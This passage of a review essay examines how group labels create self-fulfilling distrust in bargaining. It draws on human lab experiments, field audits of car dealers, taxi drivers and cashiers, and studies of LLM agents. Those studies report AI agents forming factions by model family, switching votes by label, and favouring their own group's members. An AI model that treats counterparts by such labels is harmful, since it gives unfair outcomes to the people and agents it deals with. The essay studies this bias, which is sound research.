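| Strong bias towards the agent's own label, but many unbiased agents | Follows the labels | Largely unrelated to the labels |
| Common bias towards the other label | Agents trust the other group and distrust their own | No consistent camps |

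Testing agents one at a time could show how strong their bias is, but not which state a population will reach, because that also depends on how many agents are biased. The simulated agents exchanged opinions and had no prices or deals at stake, so the results apply to the spread of distrust and not directly to bargaining. The results suggest that individual records may offer little protection if agents interpret each encounter through a label. Each agent kept its own score for every other agent, based on hundreds of exchanges, but the scores still came to follow the labels when enough agents were biased towards their own label.

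## Laboratory experiments with people

Psychologists were studying self-confirming suspicion in people before Phelps and Arrow published their models. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, drew on experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Kelley and Stahelski inferred that competitive players think everyone else is competitive too, while cooperative players think some people are cooperative and others competitive.

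Competitive players may believe this because their cooperative partners start defecting to protect themselves. A competitive player therefore meets defection from nearly everyone and never finds out who would have cooperated. Cooperative players meet both cooperation and defection, so they form a more accurate view. A guarded buyer who counts every stalling seller as a bad-faith one makes the same mistake as the competitive player.

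The evidence for this idea was mixed. *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978) pointed out that the evidence was correlational and might depend on the version of the game Kelley and Stahelski used. *Role enactment versus typology* (Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart, 1981) noted that earlier tests had left the idea in some doubt.

### A noise contest between strangers

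Snyder and Swann tested the idea more directly by assigning expectations at random. They put 108 male students into 36 groups of three. In each group, one student (the target) played a reaction-time contest against a second student and then against a third. The contest had 24 trials, and the two players took turns, three trials at a time, controlling a "noise weapon" that sent a sound to the other's headphones. Its loudness ranged from 1 (inoffensive) to 6 (irritating but not painful).

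Before the first contest, the target's opponent saw a questionnaire that the experimenters had made up but presented as the target's own. Half the opponents read about a competitive, rather cruel man who loved contact sports, and half about a kind, cooperative man who wrote poetry.

Of the opponents who expected a hostile man, 61% set noise levels that averaged in the upper half of the range, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle man. "Aggressive people play hard. I was just playing his game," one in the first group explained. The targets responded in kind, although they knew nothing about the labels. Their own noise averaged about 4.0 if they were labelled hostile and 3.1 if they were labelled gentle. This is a large difference, roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation, but with only 18 targets per label the true effect could be much smaller.

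This is the clearest laboratory evidence for the first three links of the loop, in which a label changes an expectation, the expectation changes a posture, and the counterpart responds in kind. The evidence for the next link, the record, is weaker. Opponents rated the "hostile" targets as more aggressive after the contest, but the questionnaire alone might have produced that rating.

Whether the hostility outlasted the first contest depended on how the targets explained it to themselves. The experimenters encouraged half the targets to see their use of noise as a sign of their own personality and the other half to see it as a reaction to their opponent. The targets then played the third student, who had seen no questionnaire.

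| What the target was encouraged to believe | Average noise after a hostile label | Average noise after a gentle label |
|---|---|---|
| "My noise reflects my personality" | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| "My noise reflects how my opponent treated me" | 3.35 | 3.77 |

In the first row, the gap was present from the opening trials, before the new opponent had made any noise. The new opponents also judged the targets who had earlier been labeled "hostile" to be more aggressive. In the second row, the difference was not statistically significant.

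A target in the contest could only return the noise or put up with it, while a seller in a negotiation can also make a concession, ask a question or leave. The labels described individuals, so the experiment also did not test whether one man's noise would count against others like him.

### When people expect a tough negotiator

Two sets of experiments on real negotiations produced mixed results. In Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), *Tough guys finish last*, relative novices negotiated by email with more experienced partners. The researchers told half the novices that their partner was an expert in "distributive" negotiation, which means claiming a larger share for oneself. These novices judged their partner's intentions more negatively, used more share-claiming tactics, and made less effort to find trades that would benefit both sides. They and their partners achieved lower joint gains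 than pairs in the control group. The experienced negotiators normally claimed more for themselves than the novices did, but not when the researchers had given them the invented reputation.

This evidence supports the claim that a label shapes a negotiator's expectations, which in turn shape their posture, and it shows joint gains shrinking as a result. It is weaker evidence that the counterpart becomes hostile in return, because the novices' reluctance to look for trades could have reduced the joint gains by itself.

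Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky (2003), in *From self-prediction to self-defeat*, found that people who expect a tough opponent may give way. In the first of their four studies, negotiators predicted that they would become more competitive when facing a very competitive opponent. In the second and third, negotiators who actually expected such an opponent became less competitive, setting less ambitious limits for themselves, making less demanding counteroffers and settling for worse deals. The fourth study found the same mismatch between predictions and behaviour within a single group.

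The expectation was still self-fulfilling, but in a different way. If a negotiator asks for little because they expect the other side to take most of the surplus, the other side will take most of it. Likewise, the café's agent might respond to family X's bad reputation by offering £850 instead of £650. Family X's sellers would then benefit from their reputation for toughness and have a reason to keep it.

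The number of issues may explain why the results differ. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Protecting Yourself from Competitive Expectations*, adapted from an article by Diekmann and Tenbrunsel, suggests that a tough reputation can help when price is the only issue. When there are several issues, people may be less willing to tell a tough-looking opponent what they want, and both sides then miss trades that would have helped them. This fits the theoretical argument that hostility is a reasonable response to someone who might misuse information, but not to a tough price.

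A meaningless label can determine who yields. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, had people play a Hawk–Dove game, in which an aggressive player does well against one who yields but two aggressive players both lose out. They randomly gave half the players a red label and half a blue one. A convention developed that favoured one colour. Once players expect this pattern, nobody has a reason to deviate, because yielding is the best reply to aggression and aggression is the best reply to yielding. The result is unequal, as in Kamp and Fish's bargaining model, but it involves no spiral of hostility.

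### Purple workers and green workers

Labels affect people less reliably when their own money is at stake. *Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) reviews experiments in which children divided pennies between classmates and favoured their own "red" or "blue" group. In a related experiment, teenage boys divided money between themselves and another boy, and the other boy's group made no difference. Similarly, students offered more chocolates to people who had received a gold star, but did not offer them significantly more of a $10 prize. One exception was a market with real payments, where traders randomly given stars earned significantly more of the surplus.

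One experiment in the review separated mistrust from dislike. Fershtman and Gneezy had Jewish Israeli students play two games with partners whose surnames indicated their ethnic background. In the trust game, a student could send money to a partner, the experimenters increased the amount, and the partner decided how much to return. Students sent less to men of Eastern origin. In the other game, students divided a sum and the partner had no decision to make. Ethnic background had no systematic effect on how they divided it. Students apparently sent less in the trust game because they expected these men to return less, not because they disliked them.

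Experimenters have turned Coate and Loury's model into a game to test whether expectations about a group can also change the group. In Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005), *Experience-Based Discrimination*, students play randomly assigned roles as employers, purple workers or green workers. As in the model, workers choose whether to invest, and employers see only a worker's colour and a test result before deciding whether to hire.

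In this experiment, an employer's experience with one purple worker can affect how they treat the next one. The design therefore covers the last link of the loop, which was missing from the noise contest. Like the model, it does not include retaliation.

Unequal treatment doesn't always develop in this game. According to Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, a guide to the classroom version, outcomes in which colour has no effect are also common. In *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) report that Fryer and colleagues found no systematic evidence of statistical discrimination in the standard game. De Haan and colleagues' own experiment confirmed this. The paper's subtitle, "The Curse of Competition between Workers", suggests that competition for jobs changes the result, as it does in Echenique and Li's model of two workers and one promotion.

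A group can also end up in the bad equilibrium because conditions used to be unequal. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2022) began an experiment with different investment costs for purple and green workers, and later made the costs equal. In almost all sessions, firms still hired purple workers at significantly lower rates, because they correctly expected purple workers to invest less. Purple workers invested less because they correctly expected to be hired less often.

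The experimenters also tried paying firms a temporary subsidy for hiring purple workers. The gap in hiring almost disappeared while the subsidy lasted, but mostly returned when it ended. Longer subsidies had somewhat longer-lasting effects. This is less encouraging than Komiyama and Noda's theoretical model, in which a temporary subsidy can prevent lasting underestimation. The employers' low opinion of the group is false in that model, so a few extra hires can correct it. In the experiment, the low opinion was accurate when the subsidy began, and both firms and workers had to change their expectations.

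### When the label is "AI"

People who appeared as AI earned about 18% less in the group bargaining game by Godazgar and colleagues. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found a smaller disadvantage when people bargained one-to-one with a real AI. They assigned 78 participants at the University of Osaka equally to three groups, one that bargained with other people and two that bargained with GPT-5.4.

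Two players had up to three turns to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second refused, the second made a counteroffer, and if the first refused that, the first made a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%. Participants played ten rounds, with roles reassigned each round, and the AI had no memory of earlier rounds.

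| | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less, but were no less willing to accept a low offer from it. Different expectations do not seem to explain the gap. Before playing, the two groups made similar predictions about opening offers, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for those predictions. This is only weak evidence of coarse profiling as defined here, because the label apparently changed people's offers without changing their expectations.

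The third group's results complicate one possible explanation, that people care less about a machine's earnings. Members of this group knew that their payment might depend on what an AI earned, so they could infer that an AI's points might matter to someone else too. They accepted 97.6% of the AI's low offers, but their own opening offers averaged 38.3, almost the same as when the AI's points benefited nobody. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position outweighed any added concern for the other side. Godazgar and colleagues likewise found little change in offers when players knew that an AI acted for a human.

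The lower offers did not start a cycle of hostility. The AI accepted 83% of the offers below 50 when its points benefited nobody, and talks with it failed less often than talks between people. Offers fell over the ten rounds, but at a similar rate in all three groups. People reported less anger when bargaining with the AI. However, the AI kept no record of earlier rounds and so could hardly become more hostile because of them. The experiment therefore does not test agents that keep records.

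Repeated dealings allow more room for retaliation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. In each round, each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

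Repetition makes this game resemble the assurance game. Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The table shows the player's expected total over a game.

| | Partner cooperates until somebody defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates until somebody defects | 30 × 5 = 150 | 0 + 17 × 4 = 68 |
| Player always defects | 37 + 17 × 4 = 105 | 17 × 5 = 85 |

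Cooperation is the better choice when the chance *q* that the partner will cooperate until somebody defects is at least 27% (68 + 82*q* ≥ 85 + 20*q*). The threshold in the earlier assurance game was 67%. Even so, people who could not chat with the AI cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of them always defected. The AI cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of these games. Some players may have feared that it would defect, while others may have hoped to exploit it, and their choices alone are not enough to distinguish these motives.

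One chat before each game raised people's cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. Chat worked partly because people kept almost all their promises to cooperate, though they carried out only about half their threats to punish. Without chat, the AI was less forgiving than people were, and punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average. This is direct evidence of an AI answering hostility with hostility, but the AI was reacting to a real defection, not a label.

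When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the difference was not clear in the last three games. The "AI" label therefore did not reduce cooperation here. However, chats with the AI could last three times as long as chats between people, and the two groups came from different universities, which weakens the comparison. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether the label reduces cooperation when the two sides can't talk.

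People also seemed to cooperate differently with the AI than with a person. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, was the best-fitting strategy for 40% of players facing a person, while unconditional cooperation was the best fit for 40% of those facing the AI. But these strategies look identical until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection. The AI was also very cooperative, so these figures may be of little use for predicting how people would treat a hostile one.

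### Do these effects last?

In a 2005 review of research on teachers' expectations of their pupils, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that self-fulfilling effects are real but usually small, and tend to fade instead of building up. This gives reason to doubt that self-fulfilling expectations matter much outside the laboratory. If a teacher's low opinion does limited damage over a school year, a label in a message header might do very little.

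But bargaining involves feedback that most of the classroom studies lack. A hard offer immediately reduces what the counterpart can earn, and the counterpart can respond by withholding information or leaving. A teacher also sees a pupil's work for months and can revise a first impression, while a negotiator may have only a few messages to go on. Another difference, according to Snyder and Swann, is that teachers in these experiments usually got their expectations from a credible source and may have wanted to prove their own competence by confirming them. Effects measured in classrooms may therefore overstate or understate the effects in negotiations.

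Feedback can also weaken suspicion. When people played the AI without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The players saw the AI's choice after every round, including rounds in which they had defected. The firms in the experiment by Dianat and colleagues also got feedback, but it confirmed their low opinion of purple workers, who really were investing less.

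In price bargaining, negotiators discover only some of their mistakes about the other side's limit. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which negotiators consistently underestimated how much room there was for a deal. In the espresso example, the seller would accept £600 or more. A buyer who thinks the limit is £500 may offer that, be refused and correct the mistake. A buyer who thinks it is £750 may offer that, get the machine and never learn that £600 would have been enough. Because overestimates like this go uncorrected, buyers as a group can come to see sellers as tougher than they are, even if no seller has behaved badly.

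## Field studies of bargaining and self-fulfilling treatment

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) provides the most direct field evidence that low expectations can worsen people's conduct. The researchers tracked 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain and compared each cashier's work under different managers. The study didn't involve bargaining, but the cashiers could respond to how their managers treated them, which testers in most field studies of bargaining cannot do.

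### Cashiers under biased managers

A computer program assigned shifts to match expected demand. Senior cashiers could ask for particular hours. New cashiers, who were on six-month contracts, could not, so they had no say in which manager they worked with. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so the researchers counted the 28% of cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names as minority workers. Minority and non-minority cashiers worked with equally biased managers under similar conditions.

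The researchers measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test, in which people sort names and adjectives to the left or right of a screen as fast as they can. A manager gets a higher bias score for sorting faster when North African names share a side with words like "incompetent" than when French names do. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against minority workers, and only 9% had little or none.

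Biased managers might also be worse managers in general, so Glover and colleagues compared how much minority cashiers' performance changed under a more biased manager with how much other cashiers' performance changed. The table shows the difference between these two changes when a manager's bias score is one standard deviation higher.

| | Average for all cashiers | Additional change for minority cashiers |
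|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1 percentage point |
| Time at work, compared with the schedule | about 0 minutes | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

The effect on absence is large relative to how rarely these cashiers missed a shift, while the effect on scanning speed is only about 1.5%. The chain paid cashiers for the time they worked, and Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers would have earned 2.5% more without the managers' bias. The true effects may be larger, because people who take the association test twice often get different scores, and this noise could hide almost half of the effect.

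Differences in skill can't explain these results, because the same cashiers did worse on some days than on others. The researchers' best explanation is that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers. In a telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or break times. They even said that these managers gave them less cleaning, which is usually the least popular task and requires a manager to walk over and ask. Most of the lost working time came from staying late less often, perhaps because nobody asked them to. Minority cashiers were also slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items per minute with managers they later remembered.

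This evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only half of the cashiers answered the survey, and the difference in remembering managers was 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Biased managers may also have triggered cashiers' own doubts without either side noticing. And the managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts in the data, so bad experiences with minority workers could have caused some of the bias. The researchers think this unlikely, since most of the managers had been in their stores for over ten years and had supervised many more people than just these cashiers.

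If the explanation is right, a counterpart may do worse without facing open hostility. An AI negotiator that asks a seller from family X fewer questions and sends it shorter replies could have a similar effect, even if its offers are fair.

The managers' low expectations came only partly true. Minority cashiers served 9% more customers than other cashiers on days with unbiased managers, and did about equally well on days with biased ones. A biased manager who checked the figures would therefore have found no evidence that minority cashiers were worse, and would have had no chance to see that they could be better.

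Some of the effect may have carried over to shifts with other managers. After a day with a more biased manager, minority cashiers scanned slightly more slowly for the rest of the week, even after the researchers accounted for the bias of that week's other managers. Snyder and Swann found a similar carry-over in the noise contest, but only when targets attributed their behaviour to their personality.

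The chain's records may also have affected later applicants. Averaged over all days, minority cashiers performed about as well as the others, although they did much better under unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues infer that the chain was hiring minority applicants by a higher standard, because it expected less from them than from others with the same qualifications. In line with this, 16% of the minority cashiers in the survey had more than a high-school education, compared with 5% of the others. If the inference is right, managers' treatment of current workers would lower the chain's expectations of applicants with similar names and make it harder for them to get a job. But the researchers had no data on rejected applicants and could not rule out that the chain's recruiters simply disliked minority applicants.

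The chain had little reason to notice the problem because biased managers did not have worse results overall. Minority cashiers were a small share of the staff, and the other cashiers did, if anything, slightly better under these managers.

### Car dealers and identical buyers

Field studies of bargaining are often audits, in which researchers train testers of different races or genders to behave identically and compare the offers they get. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 Chicago-area dealerships for 306 negotiations. Two testers visited each dealership about the same model, one a white man and the other a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. The testers were aged 28 to 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and said they could arrange their own financing. They did not know the study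 was about discrimination.

The tester let the dealer make the first offer, waited five minutes, and countered with the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost. At some dealerships, the tester then answered each new offer with the midpoint between that offer and the tester's last one. At others, the tester closed 20% of the gap to the sticker price each time, whatever the dealer did. The talks ended when the dealer accepted an offer or refused to continue, and no tester bought a car.

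| Tester | Dealer's average profit at the first offer | Dealer's average profit at the final offer |
|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 |

The gap between white women and white men could be due to chance, but the gaps between Black testers and white men are too large to be chance, and they grew during the bargaining. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer to the white man was better than the final offer to the other tester.

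The order of the groups is less certain. Only five testers were Black men, so their individual manner might have affected the results. In an earlier Chicago test, which *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) extended, Black women faced the highest markups, more than three times those for white men.

Ayres and Siegelman looked for signs of dislike and found few. Black testers did no better with Black salespeople or at Black-owned dealerships, though the researchers could identify only nine such dealerships. Salespeople spent about 13% longer with Black and female testers than with white men, which would be surprising if they wanted to avoid those customers. However, dealers made hostile remarks about race or gender in about 4% of the tests.

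Other evidence also suggested that dealers were guessing how much each buyer would pay. They opened at the full sticker price with only 9% of the white male testers but 29% of the others, as if they expected white men to know that the price was negotiable. In a national survey, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents thought the price was not negotiable. Dealers were also more than 2.5 times as likely to ask testers who were not white men how they had got to the dealership, and the answer may reveal how easily a buyer can shop around. But Black testers got no better offers in the suburbs, where few Black people lived and their long trip should have suggested that they were shopping around.

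Charging a group more based on such guesses is Phelps-type pricing, as in the earlier two-price example. Some dealerships may earn half their profits from a tenth of their sales, so charging a whole group a high price can be profitable even if its members would pay less on average. Ayres and Siegelman thought such pricing was a better explanation than dislike, but concluded that their data did not strongly support any single theory.

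### Changing what sellers can infer

If sellers are using a buyer's group to guess what the buyer would pay, the gap in offers between groups should shrink when researchers give sellers better evidence or make the group uninformative. List (2004) took this approach in *The Nature and Extent of Discrimination in the Marketplace*, with over 1,100 people in the market for sports cards. He sent real card show visitors to dealers as buyers and sellers, each with a price limit. White women and nonwhite men in their twenties, and white men over 60, all of whom he called minorities, got worse initial and final offers than white men in their twenties.

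Autor's (2009) lecture slides, *Discrimination in the Labor Market Part II*, describe the price limits and the follow-up experiments. Buyers could pay up to $50 or $80 for a card that usually cost them about $100, and sellers had to get at least $80 for a card that usually brought them about $30. As these limits would suggest, only about 3% of the negotiations ended in a trade, so the study is mainly evidence about offers rather than deals.

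To test for dislike, List asked dealers to divide $5 between themselves and an anonymous person from one of the four groups, and found no strong evidence of dislike. He then had dealers bargain with people whose limits he had set at random. When dealers knew this, they could infer nothing about a person's limit from their group, and they treated the groups similarly. When he did not tell dealers how he had set the limits, they made worse offers to minorities. The comparison is imperfect because the card was defaced and worthless in the first case but had a market value in the second.

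List also held auctions to find the most people would pay or the least they would accept. These limits varied more among minorities than among young white men, and dealers seemed to know this. As in the car market, such variation can make a tough offer profitable.

*Gender differences in bargaining outcomes* (Castillo, Petrie and colleagues, 2013) found that men got worse deals than women. Six men and six women negotiated fares with male taxi drivers in Lima, where taxis have no meters. Each passenger asked the price of a trip and, as passengers in Lima often do, answered every quote with the same low offer until the driver accepted it or drove off. If the driver accepted, the passenger took the ride.

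In 1,090 negotiations, drivers' first quotes were 0.22 soles (3.3%) higher for men than for women, and the last price they would accept was 0.32 soles (5.6%) higher. Negotiations with men failed 68.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% of those with women. Drivers might have expected men to pay more, or they might have preferred female passengers.

A second experiment, with 488 negotiations, separated these explanations. Taxis in Lima often queue behind one that is already negotiating, in case the talks fail. The passenger asked the first driver for a price, visibly refused it, and then bargained with the driver waiting behind. Someone in a hurry is less willing to refuse a ride and wait for another, so a refusal suggests that the passenger isn't willing to pay much. The first drivers quoted men 0.30 soles more than women, but the second drivers quoted both almost the same price and rejected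 them at similar rates (61.5% for men and 59.7% for women). If drivers had generally disliked carrying men, the refusal should not have removed the gap.

The drivers who queued might have been a less prejudiced group, so Castillo and colleagues also compared different times of day. A driver loses least by turning men away during the morning rush, when other passengers are easy to find. Dislike should therefore produce the largest gap then, while inference should produce the smallest, because both men and women are hurrying to work. On commuter routes, the gap was small or absent between 8 and 9 a.m. and larger after 10, as inference predicts, but the change was statistically clear on only one of the three sets of routes.

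*Gender price gaps and competition* (Machelett, 2019) found a similar pattern in quotes for car repairs in the United States. Shops quoted women about 2% more than men, and the gap disappeared when women indicated that they could easily shop around. The gap was also smaller where more repair shops were nearby.

These results suggest that one informative action by a buyer can outweigh a label, as handing over the service history did in the espresso example. But in Lima, the second driver had to see the passenger refuse the first driver. Similarly, an AI negotiator would need a trustworthy way to show a new counterpart what it had done elsewhere.

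The direction of a gap can also differ between markets. *Gender Discrimination in Online Markets* (Cotropia, Masur and Schwartz, 2023) found that women sold baseball cards on eBay for more than men did, in contrast to the repair quotes. A label that leads to worse offers in one market may therefore lead to better ones in another, and testing an AI negotiator in a single market could miss this.

### What a script leaves out

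An audit's script makes unequal offers easier to interpret, but it prevents the tester from responding as a real buyer might. Suppose one dealer's second offer is $900 above cost and another's is $1,900. A tester who began at cost and splits the difference will offer the first dealer $450 above cost and the second $950. The script requires the tester to concede more to the tougher dealer, while a real buyer might become angry, hide their budget or leave. Castillo and colleagues used a fixed offer partly to avoid this problem, but their passengers could not retaliate either. List's participants had more freedom, but his experiments compared dealers' offers to each group, not how people reacted to them.

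Real buyers may be able to undo some of the unequal treatment. Pinelopi Goldberg's 1996 analysis of a US consumer survey found no statistically significant difference between the average prices that white and minority buyers paid for new cars, although prices varied more among Black buyers. She argued that dealers might quote Black buyers higher opening prices even if the average final price was the same. Ayres and Siegelman warned that their results might not apply to ordinary buyers, who may not bargain as their testers did.

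Even carefully trained testers may differ in demeanour when they meet sellers in person, and *Race effects on eBay* (2015) notes that such differences are hard to rule out completely. That study avoided the problem by changing only the hand in a photograph. Cards in a dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% less than cards in a light-skinned one. Researchers can use the same method in tests with AI agents by changing one line of text and nothing else.

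Audits can't show how buyers respond to unequal treatment, but they do show how it can distort a record. Every passenger in Lima followed the same script, but talks with men failed more often, so a log of outcomes alone would make men look like more difficult customers. In Chicago, dealers tried to accept an offer in 25.6% of the negotiations with white men and 14.9% of those with other testers, who used the same script. These results support the fourth link of the loop, the misleading record. Neither study tested whether sellers used such records to decide how to treat the next buyer.

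## Experiments in which AI agents see group labels

In tests with AI agents, researchers can change a single label and, unlike in the audits in Chicago and Lima, let both sides respond freely.

An early example, *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Six players paired up to row boats across a river. In this assurance game, paddling was fast if both partners did it, but a player who paddled alone lost reward. Flailing was slow but safe. Every player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it individually.

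Each learner trained among 20 bots with fixed habits. Half of the bots were paddlers, and half were purple. The researchers varied how closely colour matched paddling, then tested the learners among new bots whose colour was unrelated to whether they paddled. The closer the match had been in training, the more the learners chose partners by colour in the test. They relied on colour less if they had trained with eight races per game instead of two. Learners with a memory relied on colour less in the last race than in the first, while those without one relied on it more. Even the learners with a memory made little use of what they could see of each individual's rowing.

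This is Phelps-type discrimination that outlasted the difference that had justified it. The bots' habits were fixed, so the learners' suspicion could not make the bots row worse. Language-model agents haven't trained with the purple and teal labels, so researchers have asked whether a label affects these agents even when nobody has taught them what it predicts.

### Factions in voting games

Del Giudice and colleagues put groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents into two games in which they only had to make a joint decision. The agents ran on three to five families of open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others it chose.

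In Leader Election, the group succeeded if one candidate got at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove one another, and each removal required about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it shrank to the size of its smallest family before time ran out. No agent earned anything for itself, and the instructions did not mention forming groups.

Some groups saw no family labels, some saw every agent's true family, and some saw shuffled labels that gave every agent the wrong family. In other runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

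The researchers first measured factions by who influenced whom. Whenever one agent sent its vote to another, they checked whether the recipient voted the same way in the next round, and compared how often this happened when the two agents shared a label and when they didn't. They also used an algorithm to sort the agents into clusters whose members often agreed, without using the labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the labels. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They counted a setting as factional only if both measures passed statistical tests across 50 runs.

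| What the agents saw | Match in Leader Election | Match in Exclusion | Factional settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No family labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0 of 12 |
| True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 12 of 12 |
| Shuffled families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 12 of 12 |

When the labels were shuffled, the factions followed the announced families much more closely than the true ones. In one game, a Qwen agent that had been told it was GPT switched its vote because "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Colour labels also produced factions in every setting, with a match as high as 0.95, so the reputations of particular model families can't be the main cause.

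When the researchers asked models without a label to name their own model family, only 35% of the answers were right. Models with a false label repeated it 78% of the time.

The factions made groups slower and less successful. On average, groups that saw true labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text (measured in tokens), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Success fell most in Exclusion with 12 agents, from 83% to 50%. The average success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was so hard that only 8 of 100 groups without labels succeeded, and no groups with labels did.

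Labels also did damage in another test, where the questions had right answers. Each group elected a leader, whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's. True labels lowered the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% with 9 agents and from 72% to 64% with 12. In one game, a Qwen agent dropped the right answer after hearing a different one from two other Qwen agents. The group then elected one of those two and got the question wrong.

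These results don't show that the agents expected worse conduct from other families. When any leader will do, agents need some way to agree on one, and a shared label is an obvious basis for choosing. The employers in Basu's focal-point model favoured one race for the same reason. The instructions for Leader Election may also have encouraged this by saying that the leader would speak to humans for the group, which could make it seem important to have a leader of one's own kind.

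### When favouritism costs something

An agent loses nothing by voting for a fellow Qwen agent, but a buyer's agent that favours one seller over another may get a worse deal. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* tests how much this difference matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

In the main experiments, eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded what it gave, received and saw. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the log and with or without group labels. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gave its own group's member minus the number it gave the other group's member.

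In the free version of the final decisions, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the costly version it could keep some. The table shows how much favouritism the label produced without any history, and how much the ten rounds of history added.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
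| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when giving was free. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. The history effect rose to about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. History had added little when giving was free because agents gave most of the points to their own group based on the label alone.

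This may explain why labels had strong effects in the voting games, where agents gave up nothing by showing favouritism. The café's agent has its principal's money at stake, so the label "model family X" might affect it less than what it has seen family X do. But the points in these experiments were only numbers in a prompt, and an agent trained to save its principal real money might behave differently.

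The history effect grew as agents played more rounds, then levelled off at a different point for each model. GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its maximum after two rounds. The effect also extended to newcomers. When one joined from each group, GPT-4.1 mini's history with other agents added about 3.5 points to how much it favoured one newcomer over the other. This is direct evidence for the last link of the loop, in which experience with some members of a group changes how an agent treats the others.

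### Copying what the group does

History might matter because agents become attached to their group, or because they copy what they have seen its members do. To separate these explanations, the study replaced the ten live rounds with invented logs. The table shows favouritism in the costly version, with labels shown in the log but not in the final decision.

| Invented history | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
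|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favours the other group | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Each group favours itself, but this fellow member was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 |

The third row is negative because all eighteen models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. This would not happen if agents had a fixed loyalty to their group, and it suggests that they were copying its behaviour.

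In the last row's experiment, a candidate's individual record conflicted with the group's pattern. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest OpenAI models did the opposite. Some mid-sized models shifted back towards their own group when they saw the labels during the decision. An individual record can therefore outweigh a label, but less reliably in weaker models. The agents had ten rounds of evidence about each candidate, while a negotiator making an opening offer often has none.

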